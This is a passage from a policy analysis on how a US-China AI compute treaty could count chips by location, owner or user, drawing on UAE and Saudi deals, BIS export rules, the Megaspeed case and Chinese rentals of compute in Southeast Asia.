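According to Egan's CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 on a framework that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Press accounts at the time said about a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies for their own data centers in the UAE. If the chips were B200s, G42 would receive 250,000 H100e a year and the American companies 1 million. Within two years, the American companies' share alone would exceed all the compute China hosted at the end of 2025.

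In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* describes the investments as matching, so Emirati money has to support growth in the United States as well as in Abu Dhabi.

Since 10 July 2026 some buyers in the UAE have not needed individual licenses at all. The new terms are set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. They divide buyers into four groups:

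- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a license. State-owned companies and government contractors cannot rely on this approval.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries have the same freedom: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have it until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again.
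- Everyone else needs a license or a place on the approved list. BIS intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati company.

The rule sets no annual number for the approved buyers and doesn't specify what would make G42 a US company. If G42 became one, some versions of an ownership rule would count its chips as American instead of Emirati. A location rule would count them as before, because the chips wouldn't move.

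It is less clear who may use the chips than who may receive them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the exemption applies only if the final recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. Read literally, this condition could exclude an Emirati bank that rents time on the cluster. Yet Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects Stargate UAE to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to advanced models. His claim only makes sense if "end user" means the company that runs the hardware rather than each customer who logs in. Some customers may not be Emirati. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

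Chinese companies are the one group that US rules are clearly meant to keep out. Under a second BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the threshold applies to linked data centers taken together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. The limit equals about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a 200-megawatt cluster. The rule also kept the license requirement for the UAE and its exemption for approved buyers.

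Saudi Arabia did not receive the UAE's July exemptions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes such conditions as a remnant of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's scheme for rationing chips worldwide, which the Trump administration declined to enforce and has since rescinded.

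### The case for counting the clusters as American

If the reported split holds, American companies will own about four-fifths of the chips that go to the UAE under the framework. Those companies can decide from California what runs on the chips. Stargate UAE is a mixed case because G42 is building it, but the partners' launch announcement in May 2025 named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. OpenAI is therefore the first company to consider when assessing which country could train a dangerous model on these machines next year.

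The US government also keeps some legal control over how chips in Abu Dhabi are used, even years after they leave the United States. Morgan Lewis advises data centers that US export controls can apply to a chip through its whole life, including its use, transfer, storage and disposal. Under the November rule, if a foreign data center later starts to provide restricted access to Chinese companies, chips already installed there can require a new US authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

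Export controls mostly let US officials block things, however. Officials can forbid a use, punish a company that ignores them, and withhold the next shipment, but they can't order a G42 cluster to train an American model. Export controls alone are therefore weak grounds for calling a cluster American. If they were enough, Nvidia chips almost anywhere would count as American too. Ownership and operation by American companies are much better grounds.

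### The case for counting them as Emirati or Saudi

The host government decides whether the machines run. In the UAE this control goes beyond ordinary regulation, because state-backed entities plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. Microsoft or Oracle could refuse an Emirati order, but neither could keep a gigawatt cluster running for long if the state cut its electricity.

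Local ownership also matters. A company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser is building the largest cluster, and the Emirati armed forces may buy their own advanced chips. A rule that treated all compute in the Gulf as American would count those military chips against the US cap, which makes little sense.

The risk of seizure is the hardest to weigh. In peacetime, Abu Dhabi would lose more than it gained by seizing the clusters, because it would lose its supply of new chips and the American staff who run the old ones. That could change if the alliance broke down, or if a government believed that the compute already in the country was worth more than future deliveries. Egan takes the possibility of Gulf rivalry seriously enough to recommend safeguards that keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute, which assumes that at least some of the compute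 in the Gulf is theirs.

Chips within range of Iranian missiles are worth less to the United States in a conflict than chips in Texas, so Washington could fairly ask why they should use up as much of its cap. But Iran's attacks during the war also support counting them in full, because Iran, at least, doesn't seem to regard these sites as purely Emirati. It struck neighbors that host American forces and damaged data centers that belong to Amazon, and in April its armed forces published a video that marked Stargate UAE as a potential target.

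The answer differs from one cluster to the next, which is why a single label for "Gulf compute" would fail.

| Cluster | By location | By owner | Who decides what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | UAE | United States | Microsoft and its customers |
| Amazon's sites in Bahrain | Bahrain | United States | Amazon and its customers |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | Depends on whether G42 or a US partner holds title to the chips | OpenAI and Oracle, with their customers |
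| Emirati armed forces' chips | UAE | UAE | The armed forces |
| Humain's own chips | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | Humain and its customers |

The location column seems wrong for Microsoft and Amazon in normal times, but it is right for the Emirati armed forces and Humain. Stargate UAE is the largest case and the hardest to classify, and the contracts that would show who owns its chips are private.

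### How Beijing and Washington might argue

The arguments in this part are inferences from existing policy, not positions that either government has stated.

China would probably object to any rule that left the Gulf out, because a location rule, though formally neutral, would in practice give only the American side a way around its cap. The campus in Abu Dhabi could give American companies access to several times China's current domestic compute without counting toward the American cap. China could not easily do the same, because the UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China and the November rule restricts what Chinese companies can rent from data centers that use American chips. Chinese companies could still build abroad with Huawei processors, but Huawei's output is limited and China wants most of it at home.

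Beijing could also quote Washington's own reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule should prevent companies from getting around restrictions through data centers in third countries. By that reasoning, an American company's use of an Emirati data center looks like a way around an American limit, just as a Chinese company's use of a Malaysian one would be a way around a Chinese limit. The same rule exempts companies headquartered in the US from new license requirements in Malaysia and four other countries, so Chinese negotiators could argue that the US government already treats American-owned chips abroad as American when this is convenient.

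Washington would probably reply that the UAE is a sovereign state with its own interests, and that the United States can't promise to limit what it doesn't control. American negotiators could point to G42's ownership, the UAE's power to seize the machines, and the Emirati military's right to buy its own. They might add that compute used by Emirati banks and ministries doesn't add to American power. This reply is convincing for chips that Emirati institutions own, but much less so for a Microsoft cluster that serves customers around the world.

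If the United States insisted on a strict location rule, the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies use abroad would also stay outside China's cap. Today the rule may exempt more Chinese compute than US compute, because the Gulf campus is mostly unbuilt while the Chinese rentals are largely in use. If the campus is built at full size, the rule would exempt more US compute. Each side's preferred rule could therefore depend on how long it expects the treaty to last.

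### Data embassies

The argument so far assumes that the country where a data center stands also governs it. This does not hold for a data embassy, which is a data center, or part of one, where the host country agrees to let another country's law apply to the data inside. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017, so that copies of its essential state records would survive an invasion or a cyberattack at home. Luxembourg officials may not enter the Estonian part without Estonia's permission.

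Saudi Arabia has proposed to do this on a commercial scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of site. A foreign government could have a "private hub" for its own use, under a treaty with the kingdom. A company could run an "extended hub" under the law of a foreign country that had made such an agreement. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi data center would hold customers' content under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government had designated. The law was still a draft when the public consultation closed in May 2025, so its terms could change and it may not take effect.

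Suppose an American company kept chips in an extended hub near Riyadh. The chips would draw Saudi power, but American law would govern the data on them. The hub would count as Saudi if the treaty counted compute on a country's "territory". If the treaty instead used the word "jurisdiction", as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, each government could argue that the hub belonged to the other. The main reason for counting by location is that the host can enter, inspect and seize a site, and a host that has signed away some of those powers can no longer fully answer for it.

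Virtual hubs are even more awkward, because the foreign law applies to a customer's content rather than the machine. One rack could hold American data in the morning and Indian data in the afternoon. No treaty could reassign the chips each time, so the drafters would have to count the hardware and ignore the content's legal status.

A workable clause could define location by geography alone and state that no agreement between a host and another country changes it. Chips in a data embassy would then count toward the host's total, just as an ordinary embassy remains on the host's soil despite its immunities. The host would also have to guarantee that treaty inspectors could enter, whatever it had promised the guest country. If it could not, the chips could count toward the guest country's total instead, which would remove most of the advantage of hiding them there.

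## Counting by owner, and how to decide whose company it is

An ownership rule would close the main gap in a location rule, because chips that American companies moved to the Gulf would still count toward the American cap. But companies can also sell chips. If an American company sold a Texas cluster of 1 million H100e to Emirati investors and leased it back for five years, the American count would fall by 1 million, although the same engineers would be training models on the same chips. Accountants had a similar problem with leased aircraft and ships, and since 2019 international standards have required companies to put most long leases on their own balance sheets. A treaty could similarly treat a lease that covers most of a chip's useful life as ownership.

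A data center can involve several companies, so a treaty that counts compute by owner has to specify which one counts as the owner. The US export-control bureau, BIS, chose the owner of the chips when it invited data centers to apply for approval, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A treaty could do the same, but it would then have to decide that company's nationality.

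### Five ways to give a company a nationality

Incorporation is the easiest fact to check, because a public register records it. The International Court of Justice relied on it in the 1970 Barcelona Traction case, when it refused to let Belgium bring a claim for Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. An incorporation test gives sensible results for Microsoft or Huawei, but Alibaba's parent company and ByteDance are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so their chips would count as Caymanian, or perhaps British. Any other company could get around the test within days by registering a subsidiary in a country without a cap and having it buy the chips.

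Under a headquarters test, a company belongs to the country where its senior managers run it. Alibaba would be Chinese because it is run from Hangzhou. The test still misses subsidiaries with their own offices, and companies can move. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Relocating executives costs more than registering a subsidiary, but a company with managers in three countries has some choice about which office it calls its headquarters.

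Tracing ownership up to the ultimate parent solves the problem of subsidiaries, but drafters still need incorporation or headquarters to decide which country the parent belongs to. US export controls restrict chips for any company that has its headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does. This either-or test is harmless in an export ban. Under a cap, it could count a Beijing company's subsidiary headquartered in Singapore toward both countries, so a treaty should use the ultimate parent alone. A company could still escape by selling most of its computing subsidiary to friendly investors abroad and keeping a long contract for the output.

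A majority-equity test adds up a company's shares by the nationality of the people and companies that hold them. This catches cases where several companies from one country each buy a minority stake, though the obvious way around it is for them to sell down to a combined 49%. The test can give odd results for companies with foreign investors. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60% of ByteDance, with the rest split between its founder and its employees. A strict equity test might therefore not count ByteDance, one of China's largest users of AI chips, as Chinese.

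The broadest option is effective control. Under international accounting standards, an investor controls a company if it has power over the activities that matter most, shares in the results, and can use its power to affect them. This definition can cover arrangements that don't appear in share registers. Alibaba's Cayman parent, for instance, has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China. Governments can also gain influence with very few shares. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. That gives the fund influence rather than control, though two governments could easily disagree about where influence becomes control. The evidence is mostly in private contracts, which a company could replace with unwritten agreements.

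The location of the ultimate parent's headquarters seems the best default test, since it is fairly easy to check and gives the expected answer for most large companies. Who controls the company would then be the fallback test for companies that restructure to avoid the default.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's national quotas

The US government had to make these choices in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was the closest thing yet to a set of national compute quotas, though the US wrote it alone. It limited other countries' access to chips covered by US export controls and did not count other chips.

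The rule divided the world into three groups, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, had no national quota. China, Russia, 20 other countries under US arms embargoes and Macau could expect to be refused chips. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the same was true of any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, even if it wanted the chips for a site elsewhere.

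Every other country, including Malaysia and Poland, received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The count began on 1 January 2025, so chips already in a country did not use any of its allocation.

Under the rule, new chips would count by location, toward the host country's allocation, unless an approved company bought them. BIS illustrated this exception with an imaginary company called ABC. Chips that ABC bought under an ordinary license would count toward the host country's allocation. Once BIS approved ABC, it would have its own allocation in that country, and its new purchases would no longer count toward the host's. Hughes Hubbard & Reed, another law firm, put the allocation for each approved company in each country at 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to just over 5 billion by 2027 (about 320,000 H100s).

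A second kind of approval, open only to companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners, was aimed at the big cloud providers. Their chips did not count toward a host's allocation either. Instead, the rule's text on the BIS website limited where each company could put its own fleet:

- It could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners.
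- It could place at most 7% in any single country outside that group.
- If it was American, it could place at most 50% outside the United States.

Under these limits Google, with its roughly 5 million H100e, could have kept up to 2.5 million abroad, including up to 1.25 million outside the partner countries. It could have kept up to 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times the country's whole default allocation.

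Whether the DayOne site in Johor would have broken the rule depends on who owns its chips, which is unknown. The site has an estimated 584,000 H100e, almost 12 times the default allocation. A single cloud company could have owned all of it within the 7% limit only if it had at least 8.3 million H100e worldwide, far more than Google had. Two or three approved companies could have shared the site legally.

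The percentages did not cap any company's total. An American company that doubled its fleet at home could also have doubled its fleet abroad without changing its foreign share. This suited a government that wanted its companies to grow and to keep most of their chips at home. A treaty cap would also need an absolute limit.

The rule tested a company's nationality in several ways. The location of a company's headquarters determined which kind of approval it could seek. The percentages then applied to all the chips owned by the company, its subsidiaries and its parents together, so a company could not have avoided them by moving chips to a sister company. BIS would also have checked whether Chinese interests could control or influence an applicant by other means. Approved companies had to report their joint ventures with Chinese companies and any Chinese stake or loan, except for investments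 below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed on a US or partner country's stock exchange. The conditions gave no formula for dividing chips that two companies owned jointly.

No one knows how well this would have worked. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, whose main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. Companies therefore never had to restructure to meet the quotas, so the rule shows how drafters might write such a clause but gives no evidence of how companies would respond.

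### The 50% rule and the trade truce

In September 2025 the Trump administration adopted a majority-equity test for a different purpose, export controls. Exporters need a license to send controlled goods to any company on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Before the change, a listed company's subsidiary could usually keep buying unless it was also listed. The affiliates rule, or 50% rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

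National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so a business owned 30% by one and 20% by another meets the threshold. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the third is covered even though the listed company's economic share of it is only a quarter. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a business would not be covered if a listed company held 49% of its shares and most of its board seats.

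Exporters who know that a listed party owns part of a customer, but don't know how much, must find out or apply for a license. A compute treaty would need a similar presumption, because otherwise a company could keep its chips from counting toward a cap by hiding who its shareholders are.

China's Commerce Ministry condemned the rule, and on 9 October 2025 it announced much wider export controls on rare earths. These included their own 50% test for subsidiaries of companies on China's control lists. Three weeks later the two governments reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) says the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions.

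The American suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to last a year. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS has not changed or withdrawn the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless the bureau acts again.

The episode is mildly encouraging for a treaty drafter because both governments have written the same 50% threshold into their own rules, but it also suggests that either side may treat a definition of ownership as something to trade away. The affiliates rule is also easier to apply than a compute treaty would be. Regulators applying it start with a listed company and trace ownership down to its subsidiaries, whereas under an attribution rule they would start with a chip and trace ownership up to companies or people who may be unknown.

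### Megaspeed, test by test

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips in very large quantities. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reconstructs much of its structure from corporate records. Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns Megaspeed, which had seven subsidiaries at the end of 2024, including three in Malaysia.

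Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian companies, provides cloud hosting. In June 2024 it pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba. Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain contractual obligations, and the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. A second Malaysian subsidiary, MSFusion, agreed in 2025 to buy a site in Johor for a proposed data center. These records do not show that the pledged equipment is at that site.

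Reuters later reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne carried the report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a headline that gives the total in Singapore dollars. The report describes two large entries for Apex, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which suggests full racks. If each rack held 72 chips and the entries don't overlap, they would cover about 76,000 chips, or 190,000 H100e. That is about a tenth of the 1.8 million H100e that China hosted at the end of 2025.

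The records describe agreements to supply computing power, some of which run through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The records do not name the end users, and they do not show that Chinese companies logged in or that any hardware reached China.

The claims about Alibaba go beyond what the records show. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's major cloud customers in Southeast Asia. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases by passing billions of dollars through Apex. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since late 2024, and the Singapore police confirmed their own investigation in October 2025.

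On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies on the Entity List. BIS cited a significant risk that they were diverting, or could divert, advanced chips, but named no specific violation by Apex, as Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* stresses. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count its processors and check its compliance.

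Under a treaty, the chips would have to be counted before the investigations finished. The tests give these results for the equipment that Speedmatrix pledged.

| Test | Deciding fact | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation of the chip owner | Speedmatrix is a Malaysian company | Malaysia |
| Headquarters of the group | Megaspeed has its registered office in Singapore | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | The reported chain ends at Swiftdata | Singapore, unless Swiftdata has a foreign parent |
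| Majority equity | Who holds Swiftdata's shares | Not established |
| Effective control | Whether Alibaba's money gave it power over the business | Singapore or China, depending on disputed facts |

Even the answers that point to Singapore are uncertain. When reporters visited Megaspeed's registered office in October 2025, they saw no sign of activity, and a neighboring tenant told them it had always been empty. An interior design firm seemed to occupy Swiftdata's registered address, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing either company. A headquarters test based on registered addresses would assign to Singapore a company that may have had little presence there.

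China appears in the table only under the effective control test, and the reported facts don't settle whether that test is met. A lender with a claim on equipment does not normally decide what runs on it. Large advance payments can give a customer a lot of influence, but so can being any supplier's biggest customer. Before calling the chips Chinese on this ground, inspectors would need to check whether the contracts let Apex choose the workloads, block sales to other customers or replace the managers.

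The answer would change if Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took the equipment. The chips would then belong to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and a rule based on the parent's headquarters would immediately count them under China's cap. A treaty should probably ignore a pledge until the lender enforces it, since banks worldwide take equipment as security. It could still require companies to declare large pledges to a foreign customer, so that a transfer would not be a surprise.

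The date of the count also matters. Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 list MSFusion as a subsidiary, but MSFusion said on 16 November 2026 that it had no equity links with Megaspeed. Both statements could be true if the shares changed hands in between. The treaty would therefore have to set a counting date and require companies to report sales of subsidiaries. Otherwise, a company could sell a subsidiary the day before the count and buy it back the day after.

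The Entity List additions do not name Megaspeed's Australian subsidiary, so the listing does not automatically restrict it while the affiliates rule is suspended. It would be restricted once the suspension ended, if Megaspeed still owned it. The rule would still not cover Megaspeed's US subsidiary, because it excludes American companies. A treaty that copied this exclusion would count a Chinese-owned company in California as American.

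### Joint ventures and sovereign funds

Megaspeed's owners are hard to identify, but chips can be hard to assign even when their owners are known. Suppose an American cloud company owns 60% of a joint venture with 100,000 H100e, and an Emirati sovereign fund owns the other 40%. The treaty could assign the whole cluster to the majority owner's country, divide it pro rata, or assign it to the country of the partner that controls it. The first method would put all 100,000 H100e on the American cap, the second would put 60,000, and the third would put all or none, depending on which partner has control. The treaty would also need a rule for what happens if the American company later sells 11% of the venture to the fund and loses its majority.

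| Method | American count at 60/40 | American count at 49/51 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, to the majority owner | 100,000 | 0 |
| Pro rata | 60,000 | 49,000 |
| By control, if the American company runs the cluster | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| By control, if the fund runs the cluster | 0 | 0 |

Counting the whole cluster toward the majority owner is simple, but a small change in ownership near 50% can determine whether any of it counts toward a country's cap. The American company could sell 11% of the shares, and none of the 100,000 H100e would count toward the American cap, even if the company still ran the cluster under a management contract. If an American and a Chinese company each owned exactly 50%, a threshold of "50% or more" would count the cluster twice, while "more than 50%" would not count it at all.

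Pro rata counting has no ownership threshold at which a country's count suddenly jumps, and the shares assigned to countries always add up to 100%. Its weakness is that computing power is not divided among owners the way profits are. The American company could use all 100,000 H100e for a single training run, yet only 60,000 would count toward its country's cap. Under a treaty between only the United States and China, the other 40,000 would be assigned to the UAE and count toward no cap. American companies could offer foreign funds 40% of every new cluster and build two-thirds more under the same limit, because only 60 of every 100 H100e would count.

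Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have the same options. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard, lets a company report either its equity share of a joint venture's emissions or all the emissions of operations it controls. That flexibility is tolerable in voluntary reporting, but under a treaty each government would choose the method that gave it the lower count, so the drafters would have to impose one.

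Control is the best of these methods for a cap meant to limit what a country can train, because it assigns the venture's chips to the partner that decides how they are used. Pro rata counting could be the fallback when neither partner can decide alone, as in a true 50/50 venture. The drafters should specify which powers amount to control, such as choosing the operator, allocating large blocks of computing time and appointing most of the board. They should also say what happens when different partners hold those powers.

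Pro rata counting gives especially odd results for sovereign funds. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If its stake in Google's parent company matched that average, a strict pro rata rule would assign about 75,000 of Google's 5 million H100e to Norway, even though no Norwegian official could run a job on them. A treaty that divided chips by equity would need to exclude passive investors below a minimum stake, perhaps 10%.

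A minimum stake would again tempt governments to split their holdings. A government with three funds could buy 9% through each, keeping every stake below the minimum while holding 27% in total. The Diffusion Rule's reporting conditions guarded against this by adding together stakes held by different agencies of the same government, and a treaty could do the same for sovereign funds, ministries and state-owned companies. Even then, a 5% stake with a veto over who may use the machines would matter more than a 27% stake with no say over them.

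## Counting by user, and Chinese firms renting compute in Southeast Asia

A company that rents chips doesn't move or buy them, so counts by location and by owner stay the same even if a Chinese company reserves a whole Malaysian cluster for five years. Remote access makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's compute total for Chinese companies, so a treaty that didn't count rented chips would leave out much of the compute they use.

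A user rule would include rented chips, but it is the hardest of the three rules to write. This is because a chip has one location and usually one owner but can run jobs for hundreds of customers in a week, and the contracts that name those customers are private.

### What Chinese companies rent

Reporters have documented only a handful of these rentals in any detail.

| User | Chips | Where | Chip owner or supplier | Reported | H100e |
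|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About 36,000 B200s (planned) | Malaysia | Aolani | March 2026 | 90,000 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | Japan | Datasection | December 2025 | 37,500 |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Indonesia | Indosat | November 2025 | 5,800 |
| ByteDance, through a subsidiary | Over 2,000 B200s | Norway | Nscale | September 2026 | 5,000 |

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the deals made by Tencent and by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trains AI systems for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the INF Tech deal, named the Indonesian telecom company Indosat as the buyer of the machines, and the Financial Times named the Japanese company Datasection as Tencent's supplier. Tan notes that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one.

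The length of each contract is harder to establish. According to Tan, customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years. A lease that long covers most of a chip's useful life, so an ownership rule that treated long leases as purchases would already count it. Tencent's deal may be shorter. At $1.2 billion for 15,000 chips, Tencent would pay $80,000 per chip, enough to rent one for about three years at $3 an hour. That is more than the roughly $69,000 per chip that comparable hardware in the Aolani plan would cost, and Tencent would not own the machines.

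Aolani's arrangement with ByteDance began on a smaller scale. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, and that ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. ByteDance wanted the Malaysian Blackwell cluster for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani says its customers don't own the chips or have any claim over them. If so, a rule based on ownership would trace the chips to Aolani's investors and its Cayman Islands holding company, not to ByteDance.

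The Norwegian deal shows that the name on a contract may reveal little about who uses the compute. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring accounted for 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, a British cloud company, yet Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. A treaty register that recorded only the direct customer would list the user as Singaporean.

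ByteDance has also rented from Oracle, an American cloud company. The Information reported in 2024 that some of the rented chips were in the United States, and analysts have since linked ByteDance to Oracle's sites in Johor, but there is no reliable chip count or contract length for either location. If ByteDance rents a cluster in Texas from Oracle, counting by location or by owner puts the chips under the American cap, while counting by user puts them under the Chinese one. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States but prefer other countries, where American intelligence agencies have less access.

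### The American rule on remote access

The November BIS rule that limits Chinese rentals in the Gulf applies worldwide. It is the most detailed user rule in force anywhere, although it restricts exports and sets no cap. BIS released it on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it. It took effect three days later, when the Federal Register published it, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

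Before November, the rules for buying chips differed from the rules for renting them. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could not buy B200s without a license because the controls depend on the buyer's ultimate parent company, as BIS guidance confirmed in May. The subsidiary could still rent B200s from a company that had bought them legally.

Under the new rule, whether the seller needs a license also depends on who will rent the chips. The rule covers renters from China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Exceeding the threshold of 12 million TPP takes 334 B200s, or five racks of 72, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Norwegian rental is about 6 times the threshold, INF Tech's 7 times, Tencent's 45 times and the Aolani plan 108 times.

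BIS makes the chip seller do much of the checking. The seller must obtain the data center's records of who its customers are and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight reads this as extending the ultimate-parent test to control as well as ownership. That would help with companies like Megaspeed, whose list of shareholders may not reveal who controls them.

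Chips already installed remain covered, because BIS treats a later switch to Chinese customers above the threshold as a new transfer. According to WilmerHale, this rule applies to whoever holds the chips, including American operators abroad and operators that had no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship chips without a license must warn the recipient about the rule.

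BIS also reinterpreted an October 2023 control on exports "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. The bureau now says this wording always covered chips in a data center where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. This 50% test and the 12 million TPP threshold catch different sites. A data center with 500 H100s fails the 50% test if it rents them all to one Chinese company, even though it is below the threshold. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 2% of them to Chinese companies exceeds the threshold but passes the 50% test.

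Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The consequences of missing the deadline are less clear. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would lift, while Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the penalty as future export restrictions. An operator that has all the chips it needs might risk those restrictions.

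A separate part of the rule requires licenses for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Suppliers to the exempt American buyers must send BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), its contents include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, their TPP and the transaction date. These reports contain most of what a treaty register would need to record where chips are and who owns them. The data center control applies worldwide, so it also covers the Tencent and Nscale deals in Japan and Norway, which are not among the five countries.

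The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, because they haven't been exported. It therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese company that lost its cluster in Malaysia from renting one in Virginia. That may be acceptable for an export control, since American officials could monitor the site and close it. But a cap that counted by user would miss part of China's compute if it left out such clusters.

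### The doubt about legal authority

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS then supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly given it the power. WilmerHale reads this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

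The bill would extend the legal definition of an export to include remote access to data centers, both in the United States and abroad. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that controls on physical exports let China reach American technology "through the cloud" (Associated Press, 2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version in January 2026, according to VOA, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

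The government's case looks strongest for new shipments. Six months before the rule, Tan wrote that BIS could already restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip export licenses. The case is weaker for chips that left the United States years ago without such conditions, because BIS is then regulating something close to a service between two foreign companies.

A treaty could settle the question if Congress passed a law to implement it. Without that law, an American cloud company might challenge the order to report its Chinese customers, and a court could block the order, removing the evidence the count depends on.

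### Who the user is

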